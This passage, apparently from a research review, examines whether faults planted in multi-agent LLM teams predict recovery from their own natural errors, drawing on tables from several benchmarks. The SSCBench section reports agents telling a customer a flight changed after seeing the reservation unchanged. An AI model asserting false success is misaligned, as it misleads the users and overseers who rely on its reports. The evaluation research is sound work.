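| A source | The watch's manual gives the wrong code for days off the wrist | Hardly | A second source or real data |
| An earlier message | The coder claims that it has already dealt with the zeros | Sometimes | Checking the program before reading the claim |

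Using different models is an improvement on using copies of one model. Li and Hai found a latent correlation of 0.6 between model families, which is high but far below the 1.00 for repeated samples, and Ron and colleagues found that voting among different programs reduced the average number of failures. Separate evidence can help with causes of shared errors that using different models doesn't address. In Zhou and colleagues' flat team, for example, an intact second copy of the evidence accounted for nearly all of the advantage. The correlation between natural errors therefore varies between teams, and a team with different models and separate access to the user's request may be closer to what a single-agent injection test assumes.

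Injected faults can also make agents' errors dependent on one another. Yu and colleagues' altered shared input and Jia and colleagues' critical information loss both have this effect. Even a fault that starts in one agent can spread through the team's messages until the other agents repeat it.

Such a fault can reproduce much of the damage from a shared instruction, but the team may still be able to recover in a way that it couldn't from a natural error. If an experimenter deletes the planner's sentence about zeros, a tester can still get the right answer by asking the planner whether to leave out any days. If the planner instead never noticed the sentence, it may tell the tester to include every day, which would seem to confirm the mistake.

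## Does surviving injected faults predict surviving natural errors?

A direct test would measure how often the same teams recover from planted errors and how often they recover from their own. The planted errors have predictive validity if they rank the teams in the same order as the teams' own errors do, cause roughly the same size of loss, and correctly show how much each defence helps.

A test can pass one of these checks and fail the others. Suppose team A recovers from 90% of planted errors and 30% of natural ones, and team B from 80% and 20%. The planted errors rank the teams correctly but overstate both teams' recovery from natural errors by 60 percentage points. If adding a checking agent raises A's recovery from planted errors to 98% but leaves its recovery from natural errors at 30%, the test also wrongly suggests that the checker helps with natural errors.

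### Why success rates are not enough

Recovery from planted errors is easy to calculate, because the experimenter knows which runs contain one. Recovery from natural errors is harder, because a team's success rate also depends on how often it makes them. If a share *e* of runs contains a serious natural error and the team recovers in a share *r* of those runs, then

failure rate = *e*(1 − *r*)

Suppose team A makes a serious error in half its runs and recovers from 60% of them, while team B makes one in a quarter of its runs and recovers from 20%. Both fail on 20% of their tasks, so their success rates would not show the difference in recovery that a good injection test would find. To measure *r*, researchers have to look for errors in the successful runs too, as Pitre and colleagues did for their debates.

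None of the injection studies described so far does this for agent teams. *When Agentic Executions Fail* has half of the design. It tests programs that detect faults in traces, using five agent systems, ten types of injected fault and five inputs for each combination. Every run with an injected fault has a matching run on the same input without one, so differences between tasks cannot explain differences between the two conditions. But only 25 of the 275 runs, five per system, have no injected fault, so a system that fails on a fifth of its tasks would supply about one natural failure.

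The available evidence is therefore indirect. Researchers have tested defences with and without planted errors, ranked models under different kinds of fault, and trained models on planted failures before testing them on natural ones.

### One pair of defences, with and without planted errors

Huang and colleagues come closest to testing this directly on teams. Their Challenger (an instruction to question what other agents say) and Inspector (an extra agent that corrects messages) almost cancelled the effect of AutoInject on Self-collaboration, but barely changed its score without injected faults. Another version of the paper, *The Resilience of Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024), also gives the full results for Camel. The figures are percentages of the 164 programming problems solved.

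| Team and condition | No defence | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-collaboration, nothing planted | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Self-collaboration, AutoTransform | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Self-collaboration, AutoInject | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |
| Camel, nothing planted | 62.2 | 62.2 | 61.0 | 63.8 |
| Camel, AutoTransform | 32.5 | 43.5 | 41.8 | 48.7 |
| Camel, AutoInject | 29.3 | 40.2 | 44.2 | 48.6 |

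The paper's abstract reports that the two defences recover up to 96.4% of the errors made by faulty agents. That figure is the share of lost performance that Self-collaboration regained under AutoTransform, calculated as (75.0 − 43.3) / (76.2 − 43.3). Camel regained only 55% of its loss under AutoTransform and 59% under AutoInject.

The same calculation for natural failures gives a very different result. Without planted errors or defences, Self-collaboration failed on 23.8% of the problems, and the two defences together lowered that rate by 0.6 points, or about 3% of the failures. Camel failed on 37.8%, and the defences lowered that by 1.6 points, or about 4%. In normal use, an Inspector that reads every message would have added cost and solved very few extra problems, although the results with planted errors alone suggest that it would help a great deal.

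Using both defences gave the highest score in all six rows, so the planted errors did identify the best option. They were less reliable for choosing between the two defences. Under AutoInject, the Challenger did better than the Inspector on Self-collaboration but worse on Camel. With nothing planted, both rankings were reversed.

AutoTransform gave the same order as the natural condition for both teams, possibly because it makes an agent produce its own errors, which is closer to what happens naturally. But the natural differences are only 1.8 and 1.2 points, or two to three problems each. Both orders would also match by chance one time in four.

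The small number of problems also makes the natural gain uncertain. Self-collaboration's net gain of one problem could mean that the defences fixed five problems and broke four. A 95% confidence interval for the net gain would then run from about −5 to 7 problems. Even a gain of seven would be only 18% of the team's 39 natural failures, whereas the defences recovered 93% of the loss under AutoInject.

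### Were the remaining problems too hard?

The defences might work well on natural errors that the agents can correct. The problems that Self-collaboration failed naturally were probably harder for it than the ones that AutoInject made it fail. Its analyser and tester did not prevent those 39 natural failures, and an Inspector that runs on the same model, apparently GPT-3.5, may miss the same errors.

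This is a good explanation of why the two results differ, but it does not make planted errors a better forecast of how many failures an Inspector will prevent. A developer needs that forecast to decide whether to add one. If most of the remaining failures come from problems that are too hard for the model, an Inspector will still prevent very few of them, and a test that plants errors in easy problems will not show this.

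The length of Camel's conversations suggests that difficulty may not be the full explanation. Without planted errors, its two agents took an average of 9.31 rounds when their code passed the tests and 9.79 when it failed. With planted errors, the averages were 8.89 and 11.57. Failed runs were therefore about 30% longer than successful ones with planted errors, but only about 5% longer without them. If the agents had usually noticed their natural errors and struggled to fix them, those failed runs should have been longer too.

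This is only a hint, because an injector that corrupts each repair will itself prolong a conversation by forcing the agents to keep asking for new versions. Huang and colleagues instead take the figures as evidence that extra discussion does not help with hard problems. Reading the failed conversations to see how often either agent questioned the natural error would settle which explanation is better.

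### Repairs based on natural failures

Cemri and colleagues read traces of natural failures, changed the agent team to prevent those failures, and ran it again without injecting any faults.

In ChatDev, the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion with the chief executive before they had dealt with all the user's requirements. The first repair allowed only the more senior agent to end a conversation, and told the agents that check the work to look for unusual cases specific to the task. The second repair made ChatDev repeat its phases, which it normally goes through once, until the chief technology officer confirmed that the team had dealt with every review comment, or until it reached a limit.

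On 32 programming tasks, such as writing a chess game or a body-mass calculator, ChatDev's success rate was 25.0% without repairs, 34.4% with the first repair and 40.6% with the second. The repairs gained only three and five extra tasks, though these gains of 9.4 and 15.6 points are much larger than the 0.6 and 1.6 points from the Challenger and Inspector. If the second repair made no difference and only five tasks changed, all five would change in the same direction about 6% of the time. The evidence is weaker if the repair also broke some tasks.

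The contrast is smaller on HumanEval, the set of 164 problems that Huang and colleagues also used. ChatDev scored 89.6% on it originally, 90.3% with the first repair and 91.5% with the second. ChatDev ran on GPT-4o and had few failures left to fix, so the share of failures removed is a fairer comparison. The second repair removed 21% of ChatDev's failures on the small set and 18% on HumanEval, compared with about 3% for Self-collaboration's two defences. This comparison favours the repair based on natural failures, but the 18% on HumanEval is only about three problems.

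A maths experiment gives firmer evidence that a change to a team can prevent natural failures. A student agent and an assistant agent worked together on 200 problems from GSM-Plus, a set of school maths questions altered to make them trickier. The researchers repeated each test six times.

| Version of the team | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| New prompt with a checking step | 89.75% | 89.00% |
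| Separate solver, coder and verifier | 85.50% | 88.83% |

The new prompt removed about a third of the failures with GPT-4 and 30% with GPT-4o, so the models were able to avoid at least some of these natural failures.

Better checking may not fully explain the gain, because the new prompt also told the agents what to answer when a problem lacked the information needed to solve it. In one of the MAST traces described earlier, the agents failed on this kind of problem. An injection test probably would not have suggested this rule, because planted errors test whether agents can restore a correct answer, and here the agents did not know what a correct answer looked like.

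The third version of the team had a verifier, somewhat like the Inspector, that reviewed the discussion and decided when to end it. It raised accuracy by less than one point with GPT-4, which could easily be chance, and by 4.6 points with GPT-4o. So the benefit of a defence against natural errors can depend heavily on the model, even on the same tasks.

Cemri and colleagues did not plant errors in the repaired teams, so it is unknown whether the same repairs would have done best in an injection test. The best repair, ChatDev's second, might have done poorly. It gives the agents more chances to correct the program, and those chances would help much less than in normal use if AutoInject corrupted every new version, as it does by default.

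### Different faults, different rankings

Many developers would be satisfied with a test that picks the better of two systems, even if it got the size of the benefit wrong. The best evidence on ranking comes from single agents. *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 382 tasks from professional work, such as emergency triage and customs processing. A language model, usually Gemini 3 Flash, simulated the software the agents used.

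The researchers added two kinds of fault to the simulated tools. Explicit faults were error messages such as timeouts. Silent faults were replies that had missing fields, shortened lists or out-of-date values, with no indication of a problem. By default, each run had two faults, each lasting two tool calls, and the agent could get the correct reply by trying again later. The last column of the table shows the results when GPT-5.2 simulated the tools and the researchers added no faults. All figures are percentages of tasks completed.

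| Model | No faults | Explicit | Silent | Mixed | GPT-5.2 as simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6 | 75.9 | 70.4 | 67.0 | 42.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3 | 73.3 | 63.1 | 65.2 | 28.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 68.1 | 53.9 | 63.9 | 33.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.9 | 61.0 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.6 | 59.9 | 56.0 | 51.6 | 29.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.4 | 62.8 | 45.0 | 52.9 | not tested |
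| Kimi K2.5 | 64.1 | 50.0 | 40.6 | 40.1 | 23.0 |
| GLM-5 | 62.6 | 59.4 | 52.6 | 47.4 | 23.6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.9 | 52.9 | 47.1 | 46.9 | 25.4 |

The choice of injected fault can reverse a ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed more tasks than DeepSeek V3.2 under explicit faults (62.8% against 59.9%), but far fewer under silent ones (45.0% against 56.0%). An experimenter who injected only explicit faults, such as timeouts, would have chosen Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the more robust model. Since most natural failures produce no error message, the result under silent faults is probably the better guide to how the models handle natural errors.

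The size of the loss also depends on how many faults the experimenter injects. Under mixed faults, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 71.5% of tasks with one fault per run, the same as with none. With four faults per run, it completed 60.2%. A developer who doesn't know how often real tools fail can't tell which figure to expect in use.

### Is it robustness or general ability?

The models that completed the most tasks without faults also tended to complete the most with silent faults (the rank correlation between the two columns is 0.75). But a more capable model will usually score higher in both columns even if it is no better at dealing with faults, so the correlation doesn't show that success in normal conditions and resistance to faults go together.

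Hu and colleagues partly remove the effect of ability with a robustness score, which divides a model's worst result under faults by its result without them. MiniMax M2.7, the weakest model without faults, kept 87% of its score, as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Kimi K2.5 kept only 63%. The rank correlation between the robustness score and success without faults is just 0.23, but with nine models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8. The paper does not report these correlations, but they can be calculated from its scores.

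A low correlation could mean that resistance to injected faults is a poor predictor of resistance to natural failures, but it could also arise because models differ in how often they make serious errors. Success without injected faults depends on both *e*, how often the agent makes a serious error, and *r*, how often it recovers. Two models that recover equally well from natural errors could therefore still have very different success rates.

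Software testing has a similar problem. Tests that run more of a program tend to catch more mutants and more real faults, so the two can be correlated even if mutants are a poor imitation of real faults. Just and colleagues' result is much stronger than a simple correlation because they allowed for how much of the program the tests ran. The closest equivalent for agents would be to compare several teams that run on the same model and make natural errors about equally often, and see whether the ones that recover best from planted errors also fail least in normal use.

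### Tool faults that nobody planted

The last column of the table comes close to a comparison of planted and natural faults, although Hu and colleagues ran the test to find out whether the choice of simulator matters. GPT-5.2 was a bad simulator and made errors that it had not been told to make, which from the agent's point of view are natural faults in its tools. In an emergency department, it invented two empty rooms. When an agent asked which staff were available, it left out the one specialist who could do the job. It also rejected a customer's return by enforcing a deadline that the task did not call for.

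To some extent, the models that kept more of their score under injected faults also kept more of it with GPT-5.2 as the simulator, where the errors were natural. For the eight models tested both ways, the rank correlation between the shares kept is 0.62 for silent faults and 0.48 for explicit ones. GPT-5.2 and MiniMax M2.7 ranked first and second both under silent faults and with the faulty simulator, and Kimi K2.5 ranked last in both. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main exception, ranking third under silent faults but sixth with the faulty simulator.

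This is only modest evidence that planted tool faults can predict the effect of natural ones. With eight models, a correlation of 0.62 could be due to chance. Both shares use the same score as their denominator, so random variation in that score could make them look related. GPT-5.2 may also have had an advantage as an agent working with its own simulations. Some of the simulator's errors, such as leaving out the only suitable specialist, made the task impossible, so they did not test recovery.

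The planted faults did not predict how much the faulty simulator would reduce success. Silent faults lowered the eight models' average success by 13.5 points, while the faulty simulator lowered it by 38.6 points.

### The same order for different reasons

Kwok and colleagues got a more encouraging result for ranking when they studied agents that diagnose faults in data pipelines. In each of two comparisons, three models ranked in the same order on planted faults as on real incidents, but three models are very few. The first comparison had 258 runs with planted faults and 60 with real incidents. Those 60 runs covered only ten incidents, because each model attempted each incident twice.

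The agents also behaved differently in the two conditions. In the runs with planted faults, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini never opened the available user reports of the problem, and GPT-5 opened them in only 3.5% of runs. When these models named the wrong part of the pipeline, they tended to choose one too close to where the symptom appeared. In the runs with real incidents, the user's report was the task itself, and every model opened it every time. When the models were wrong in these runs, they blamed the source data or something unrelated, never a part too close to the symptom.

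The models therefore ranked in the same order on the planted faults as on the real incidents, but they failed in different ways. A developer who relied on the planted faults might have worked on getting agents to read users' reports, which would have made no difference on the real incidents.

The real incidents were also partly artificial. The researchers took a faulty database query that a real user had written and placed it in a report, within an otherwise sound set of data. The correct answer was therefore always the report. This may have made the incidents unusually easy for an agent that tended to suspect the report's own logic, which could partly explain why GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time.

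The results for separate kinds of planted fault show how the ranking could have gone wrong. The table gives the share of runs in which each of the three models in the second comparison found the correct cause and had looked at enough evidence to support it.

| Planted fault | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate keys | 100% | 23% | 0% |
| Tables joined on the wrong column | 96% | 77% | 50% |
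| Wrong time boundary | 100% | 92% | 8% |
| Missing uniqueness rule | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| Missing values | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| Renamed column | 8% | 12% | 15% |

The models rank in the same order on five of the six kinds of injected fault as on the real incidents. On renamed columns, the order is exactly reversed. The differences in that row are small and could be chance, but an experimenter who had injected only renamed columns could not have known that. Results on the other five kinds would not have shown that DeepSeek V4 Flash would find the cause of only 5% of the real incidents.

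The agents were investigating faults they had not made, so the results are better evidence about measuring diagnostic skill than about whether a team can survive its own mistakes.

### Learning from planted failures

*Aegis* provides a larger comparison of planted and natural failures, also for diagnosis. It tested how well language models could read the trace of a failed run and name the agents responsible. The planted failures came from its own pipeline, and the natural ones came from Who&When. It scored the answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only when a model names most of the faulty agents and few of the others.

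Among models with no special training, scores on planted failures predicted scores on natural failures well. Across the 12 such models with published scores, from Qwen2.5-7B to o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rank correlation between the two is 0.86. Differences in general ability probably explain much of this correlation, but planted failures would still have worked quite well for choosing a model to diagnose natural ones.

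The results changed when the researchers trained models on planted failures. Some models learned by imitating correct answers, and others by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. The table shows how many F1 points each model gained at naming the faulty agents.

| Model and training | Gain on planted failures | Gain on natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without reasoning, imitation | 43.5 | 17.7 |
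| Qwen2.5-14B, imitation | 40.8 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, imitation | 32.5 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B without reasoning, rewards | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewards | 14.0 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rewards | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning, rewards | 1.5 | 15.2 |

All seven models improved on natural failures, so some of what they learned from planted failures carried over. But the size of a model's gain on planted failures did not predict its gain on natural ones (rank correlation −0.14). For example, Qwen2.5-14B's score on planted failures rose from 35.8 to 76.5 through imitation, while its score on natural failures rose only from 49.9 to 51.1.

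Part of the reason may be that Aegis often plants errors in two or more agents, whereas each run in Who&When has only one agent to blame. A model that has learned to name several agents will also name agents that aren't to blame, which lowers its score. It may also have learned patterns specific to Aegis.

Naming the type of error was harder still. Training by imitation raised Qwen2.5-14B's score on natural failures from 1.6 to 9.9, still below the 14.9 that o3 scored without such training. These scores are less reliable than those for naming agents, because Who&When describes each mistake in free text, which the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash convert into MAST's failure modes.

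Kong and colleagues describe the results on Who&When as strong generalisation. That is fair for Qwen3-8B, but not for the 14-billion-parameter model's ability to name the faulty agent. Planted failures may be a better measure of systems that nobody has adapted to them. Similarly, if a developer keeps adjusting an agent team's prompts until the team survives AutoInject, its score may rise because the agents have become good at spotting the injector's typical errors.

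Good diagnosis also does not make a team robust. A model that diagnoses a trace sees the whole run and has been told that the team failed. The tester in the pulse program sees a plausible average of 54 during the run, without being told that anything is wrong. It has to doubt that number unprompted, work out that the zeros should not count, and persuade the coder to change the program. A model could become much better at explaining afterwards that the planner forgot the zeros without becoming any more likely to question the average during the run.

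## How can injection tests be made more informative?

Injection tests usually produce a rate, such as the share of runs in which a team fails after an experimenter plants an error, but the rate alone does not explain the failures. A tester agent that approves a wrong program may have ignored evidence of the mistake, or it may never have seen any. A developer would fix the first problem by changing how the agent weighs evidence, and the second by making it examine more evidence.

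### Did the evidence arrive in time?

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, October 2026) separates these two cases for single agents that use tools. In one test, a customer asks an airline's agent to change a flight. The experimenters block the change, but the booking tool still reports success. An agent that looks up the reservation afterwards will see the old flight.

In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed before looking up the reservation. In another, it looks up the reservation first, sees that it still lists the old flight, and tells the customer that the flight has changed anyway. Both agents make the same false claim, but only the second had already seen evidence against it.

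The timing rule compares *T*ₑ, the step at which evidence against the false fact becomes visible to the agent, with *T*ₛ, the step at which the agent first uses that fact in a message or a tool call. A run shows that the agent ignored evidence only if *T*ₑ comes before *T*ₛ and the agent still treats the false fact as true. The evidence must concern the same reservation, come from a source that the experimenters did not alter, and be enough for the agent to see the contradiction. He and colleagues also included a case only if they could show a permitted series of steps that would reveal the evidence in time.

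The study tested four kinds of fault on five models, for 1,191 faulted runs in total. Its main analysis of the false success message covers 141 runs, and the agents relied on the message in 101 of them. In 44 of those 101 runs, the agent saw the unchanged reservation, 17 times before first using the false information and 27 times after. In the other 57, the agent never saw the unchanged reservation.

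The agents therefore accepted the false message in 72% of runs, but that rate is a poor estimate of how often they ignore evidence. The table shows when the evidence arrived in each of the 141 runs, including those in which the agent avoided the error.

| Model | Before first use | After first use | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 20 | 3 |
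| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 57 | 27 | 57 |

The evidence arrived in time in 57 runs, and the agents relied on the false message in 17 of those (30%). DeepSeek V4 Pro relied on it in all 30 of its runs, but it never looked up the reservation in time, so the test doesn't show whether it would have ignored the evidence. It may only need a reminder to check. When the researchers removed a cue that encouraged four of the models to look up the reservation, the number of runs with timely evidence fell from 54 to 0 out of 115, and the number in which the agents relied on the false message rose from 76 to 115.

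Another fault gives much stronger evidence of a failure to reason. It changed a trip's return date to one before the departure date. Both dates appeared in the same tool result, so the contradiction was visible from the start, but the agents relied on the false date in all 149 runs.

Some agents that make a false claim later drop it. Of the 17 agents that saw the unchanged reservation in time and still made the false claim, 14 stood by it at the end, whereas 26 of the 27 that saw it too late had dropped the claim by then. But dropping a claim does not undo a refund or a booking that the agent made because of it, so He and colleagues recommend reporting prevention, later correction and repair separately.

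The same rule could apply to the tester of the pulse program. If an experimenter plants the wrong divisor, the tester gets contrary evidence when it works out an average independently. A tester that approves the program before working out an average has failed to check. In the natural run, the tester never receives the sentence about zeros, so it cannot have ignored it. The rule requires careful labelling, and the best automated method that He and colleagues tried found the exact step where an agent first relied on the false fact in only about half of cases.

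### How much of the failure did the fault cause?

Some runs with a planted error would have failed without it. To account for this, *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) ran each task twice with the same model. In one of the two runs, a program changed one argument of the agent's first tool call before the tool received it. For example, if the agent asked for the weather in London, the tool might look up Manchester.

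Over 1,085 pairs and seven models, the error rate was 52.4% without the change and 74.5% with it. Only the changed run was wrong in 286 pairs, and only the unchanged run was wrong in 47, so the estimated effect is (286 − 47) / 1,085, or 22.0 percentage points. Without the paired runs, a reader might have attributed the whole 74.5% to the injected wrong argument.

Pairing runs does not remove random variation. Two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini gave different results on about 15% of tasks, even at temperature zero. A second undisturbed run of each task would show how many pairs differ without an injected fault, but it would bring the total to three runs per task.

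Pairing also fails if the scoring is bad. On the same 1,085 pairs, scoring by a panel of three language models showed an effect of only 2.5 points. The panel compared each answer with a stored reference such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which describes the task without containing the right answer. Gurram's own scoring program instead recalculated what the tools should have returned.

Gemini 2.0 Flash called no tool in 165 of its 175 runs with a planned fault, so those runs had nothing to corrupt. It was wrong about 95% of the time in both conditions, and the effect of 0.6 points made it seem almost immune. An earlier version of the study counted this as the model rejecting 95% of the planted errors. A test should therefore report how often the fault took effect, as Zhou and colleagues do.

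Looking only at the runs where it did take effect creates another problem. In the 376 pairs where the changed call ran without any technical error, the effect was 44.7 points. But the agent's behaviour after the injection helped decide which pairs were in that group, so the comparison is no longer a clean experiment. (The models are also old, and the software around them caused many of the missing tool calls, so neither figure is a good guide to current agents.)

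Paired runs, with and without the fault, let researchers plant errors in hard tasks. *Aegis* and SSCBench leave these tasks out because they use only tasks that the agents had already solved. If a team solves a hard task in 40% of undisturbed runs and 25% of faulted ones, the fault lowers the success rate by 15 percentage points, even though researchers can't be certain that it caused any particular failure.

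Injection tests on harder tasks need many more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 40% to 25%, an experimenter needs about 150 runs in each condition. On an easy task, about 16 runs per condition are enough to detect the same proportional loss, from 100% to 62.5%.

Difficulty may matter less than this suggests. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models and found no systematic link between the difficulty of a task and how well agents withstood disturbances. But their disturbances were technical faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions. An agent can retry a failed call as easily on a hard task as on a simple one, but it may be much worse at spotting a wrong argument on the hard task.

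### Weighting results by how often errors occur

Even sound measurements for each kind of error can produce a misleading total. If *w*ₖ is the share of a team's natural errors that are of kind *k*, and *r*ₖ is the rate at which the team recovers from that kind, then

overall recovery = Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ

Suppose a team recovers from 90% of wrong code lines, 60% of lost messages and 20% of forgotten requirements. If an experimenter injects the three equally often, the average recovery rate is 57%. If the team's natural errors are 20% wrong lines, 20% lost messages and 60% forgotten requirements, its overall recovery rate is 42% (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2). The experimenter can reweight the results this way without rerunning the tests.

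The shares have to describe all the team's errors, including the ones it corrected. If the 20/20/60 mix came only from failed runs, it would underrepresent wrong lines, because the team usually catches them. Dividing each share by the rate at which the team fails to recover from that error (0.1, 0.4 and 0.8) and rescaling to 100% gives the original mix, which is about 62% wrong lines, 15% lost messages and 23% forgotten requirements. The overall recovery rate would then be 69%. So a collection such as Who&When, which contains only failures, can't supply the weights directly.

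An injector may also be unable to produce some kinds of error. If those kinds make up 30% of natural errors and the weighted recovery rate on the rest is *r*, overall recovery is between 0.7*r* (if the team never recovers from the missing kinds) and 0.7*r* + 0.3 (if it always does). With *r* at 42%, the range is 29% to 59%. More runs of the same test would estimate *r* more precisely but would not narrow this 30-point range.

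The errors an injector can't produce also affect comparisons between teams. Suppose they make up 30% of each team's errors and nothing else is known about them. If *r* is a team's recovery rate on the errors the injector can produce, team A is certain to recover more often than team B only if 0.7*r* for A is above 0.7*r* + 0.3 for B, which requires a lead of about 43 points in *r*. The gap could be larger than 30% for an injector that only changes what one or two agents write or do, since the failure modes it can directly produce make up about 42% of MAST's labels.

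Weighting corrects the mix of errors but not differences between planted and natural errors of the same kind. In the arithmetic experiment by Wu and colleagues, planted errors that almost exactly matched natural ones were still much easier to correct, and no choice of weights would have removed that difference.

### Finding a team's own failure modes

MAST's shares are poor weights for any particular team, because even ChatDev and MetaGPT had very different failure profiles on the same tasks. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor, AdaMAST, which builds a separate taxonomy for each system from its traces.

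AdaMAST first has language models read a sample of traces and describe the task, the agents' roles and any recurring problems. The models then propose failure modes at three levels: the system as a whole, particular roles, and the subject matter. For a team that writes competitive programs, for example, they can propose a mode that MAST lacks, in which an agent takes the best-looking option at each step on a problem that needs a more thorough method.

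After removing duplicates, AdaMAST has four language models label the same five unseen traces. It accepts the taxonomy if their average kappa for broad types of failure is at least 0.75 and the modes cover enough of the failures. Otherwise it merges, adds or rewords modes and tries again, up to five rounds in all. This tests whether the modes can be applied consistently, not whether they are correct. A separate comparison with expert labels on TRAIL is better evidence that the modes are correct. When the same panel of models did the labeling, their agreement with the experts reached a kappa of 0.68 using AdaMAST's modes and 0.52 using TRAIL's own hand-written categories.

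The taxonomies for different kinds of work had little in common. Across six domains, pairs of taxonomies shared an average of only 14% of their combined failure modes. In the systems where the researchers counted labels, the most common fifth of the modes accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of all labels. An experimenter might therefore cover most of a team's labelled errors by injecting four or five well-chosen faults.

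Cemri and colleagues use these modes to improve agents, not to plant errors, but the modes could easily be used for both. Suppose AdaMAST's labels for 100 runs of the pulse team showed that the planner dropped a rule about which data to exclude in 30 runs and the coder used a wrong index in 10. An experimenter could then inject dropped rules three times as often as wrong indices. Because AdaMAST also labels successful runs, these counts would reflect the mix of all errors more closely than counts from failed runs alone.

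A common failure mode may still be harmless. In the taxonomy for a set of maths olympiad problems, one mode about breaking formatting instructions appeared in every trace. Counting labels doesn't measure how much damage a mode does, but researchers could measure it by injecting the mode into some runs and comparing them with runs where it wasn't injected.

The weights also go out of date. As a search program repeatedly redesigned the olympiad team, 12 of the 28 modes in use midway had stopped appearing by the 92nd round. Anyone who changes a team's prompts, roles or model would need to collect new traces to check whether the old proportions still hold.

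### Replaying errors the team has really made

The most direct way to make planted errors resemble natural ones is to reuse errors that agents have made on their own. CORRECT does this in part by modelling its errors on marked failures. Two benchmarks for agents that operate phones and computers go further and put agents into situations that real mistakes created.

*AndroidFlux* (2026) replays the recorded actions of a failed run up to the error and then hands control to the agent under test. The agent sees those actions as its own, with no sign that anything is wrong. If the same model made the original mistake, the test measures whether it can recover from its own error. Every other model can start from the same state, so differences between them come from how they recover.

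For an agent team, an experimenter would restore every agent's history to the point just after the planner forgot the zeros and let the run continue. The planner would still be unaware of the rule, unlike a planner that had stated the rule in a successful run before an experimenter deleted the sentence. Repeating the continuation 20 times would also give a recovery rate for that error, whereas the original run gave only one outcome.

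Restoring the state can take a lot of work. In *AndroidFlux*, repeating the actions failed to reproduce the error in 15 of 80 cases, and people had to reconstruct the phone's state by hand. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) converts each recorded run into a common format, repairs the steps before the main error so that only one root cause remains, and checks that the replay ends in the recorded state. It then hands the run over to the tested agent at up to six points, from immediately after the error to 25 steps later.

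This produced 2,250 test cases, but the number of cases per point falls from 602 at the first point to 231 at the last, partly because the benchmark leaves out any point after the error has become obvious. A larger share of the later cases therefore involve errors that stay hidden for a long time, so a lower score on them would not be due to the delay alone. Removing the other mistakes also makes the cases simpler than many natural runs.

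Both benchmarks draw on failed runs, so they oversample errors that are hard to recover from. Including mistakes from successful runs would correct this, although someone would have to find them first. A collection of one model's errors also becomes less useful when a developer switches to another model.

*ProbeAgent* (2026) takes an explanation of a natural failure and builds related tasks in which the same mistake could happen again, without planting or replaying anything. For the pulse team, one such task might be to average a month of step counts in which −1 marks a missing day. If there are at least three such tasks and the mistake recurs in at least two thirds of them, *ProbeAgent* attributes it to the agent's general behaviour. The errors are completely natural, but the experimenter cannot control whether one appears, and a language model has to judge whether it is the same mistake.

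### Faults that reach several agents

To imitate a shared cause of errors, an experimenter can plant one fault in a source that several agents read, as Yu and colleagues did with shared input. The experimenter has to know which agents depend on which sources, which can be hard to tell because sources that look separate can have the same origin.

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a method for groups of reviewers that vote on an action. The method lists the reviewers that each possible fault can reach, then calculates the smallest number of faults that together reach enough reviewers to approve the action. If three of five reviewers must approve, and one outdated data feed reaches three of them, the number is one. A single fault can reach two reviewers who use different services if both services query the same database. Adding reviewers without raising the number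 of votes required cannot increase the number of faults needed.

Such a map shows where to plant a common fault, but it depends on a complete record of where each agent's information comes from. If the record misses a connection, the team looks safer than it is. A fault that reaches a reviewer may not mislead it. The paper's results are mathematical proofs and simulations, so only an injection test on real agents would show how often such faults mislead reviewers.

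The effect of a shared model is harder to imitate than that of a shared document, because editing a message cannot give three reviewers the same blind spot. An experimenter could instead collect natural errors that several copies of the model have missed and plant them in new runs. This would require searching old traces, as replaying a team's own errors does.

### Changing the instructions and the checks

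Technical faults may no longer reveal much about current agents. When Rabanser and colleagues made tool and API calls fail with 20% probability, most models kept nearly all their accuracy. The models still differed clearly in how well they handled instructions that were reworded without changing their meaning. A forgotten requirement is more serious than a new wording, so injecting faults into the specification is a promising way to find differences between teams.

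Tests that use vague instructions are harder to score, because a team may have no way of knowing what the instruction meant, as in the test by Jia and colleagues. The experimenter should leave the missing information somewhere the team can find it, for example with a simulated user who answers questions, and count a sensible question as a success. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) does something similar for tool faults by building an alternative way to recover into every task.

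An experimenter can test a team's checks by removing the tester's instruction to run the program on real data, then planting an error that running it would have exposed. Each test has to fit one team's design, which makes results harder to compare across teams. Existing software offers limited help. For example, the injector in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* does not yet cover faults in workflow, memory and coordination.

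### What simple random injection does well

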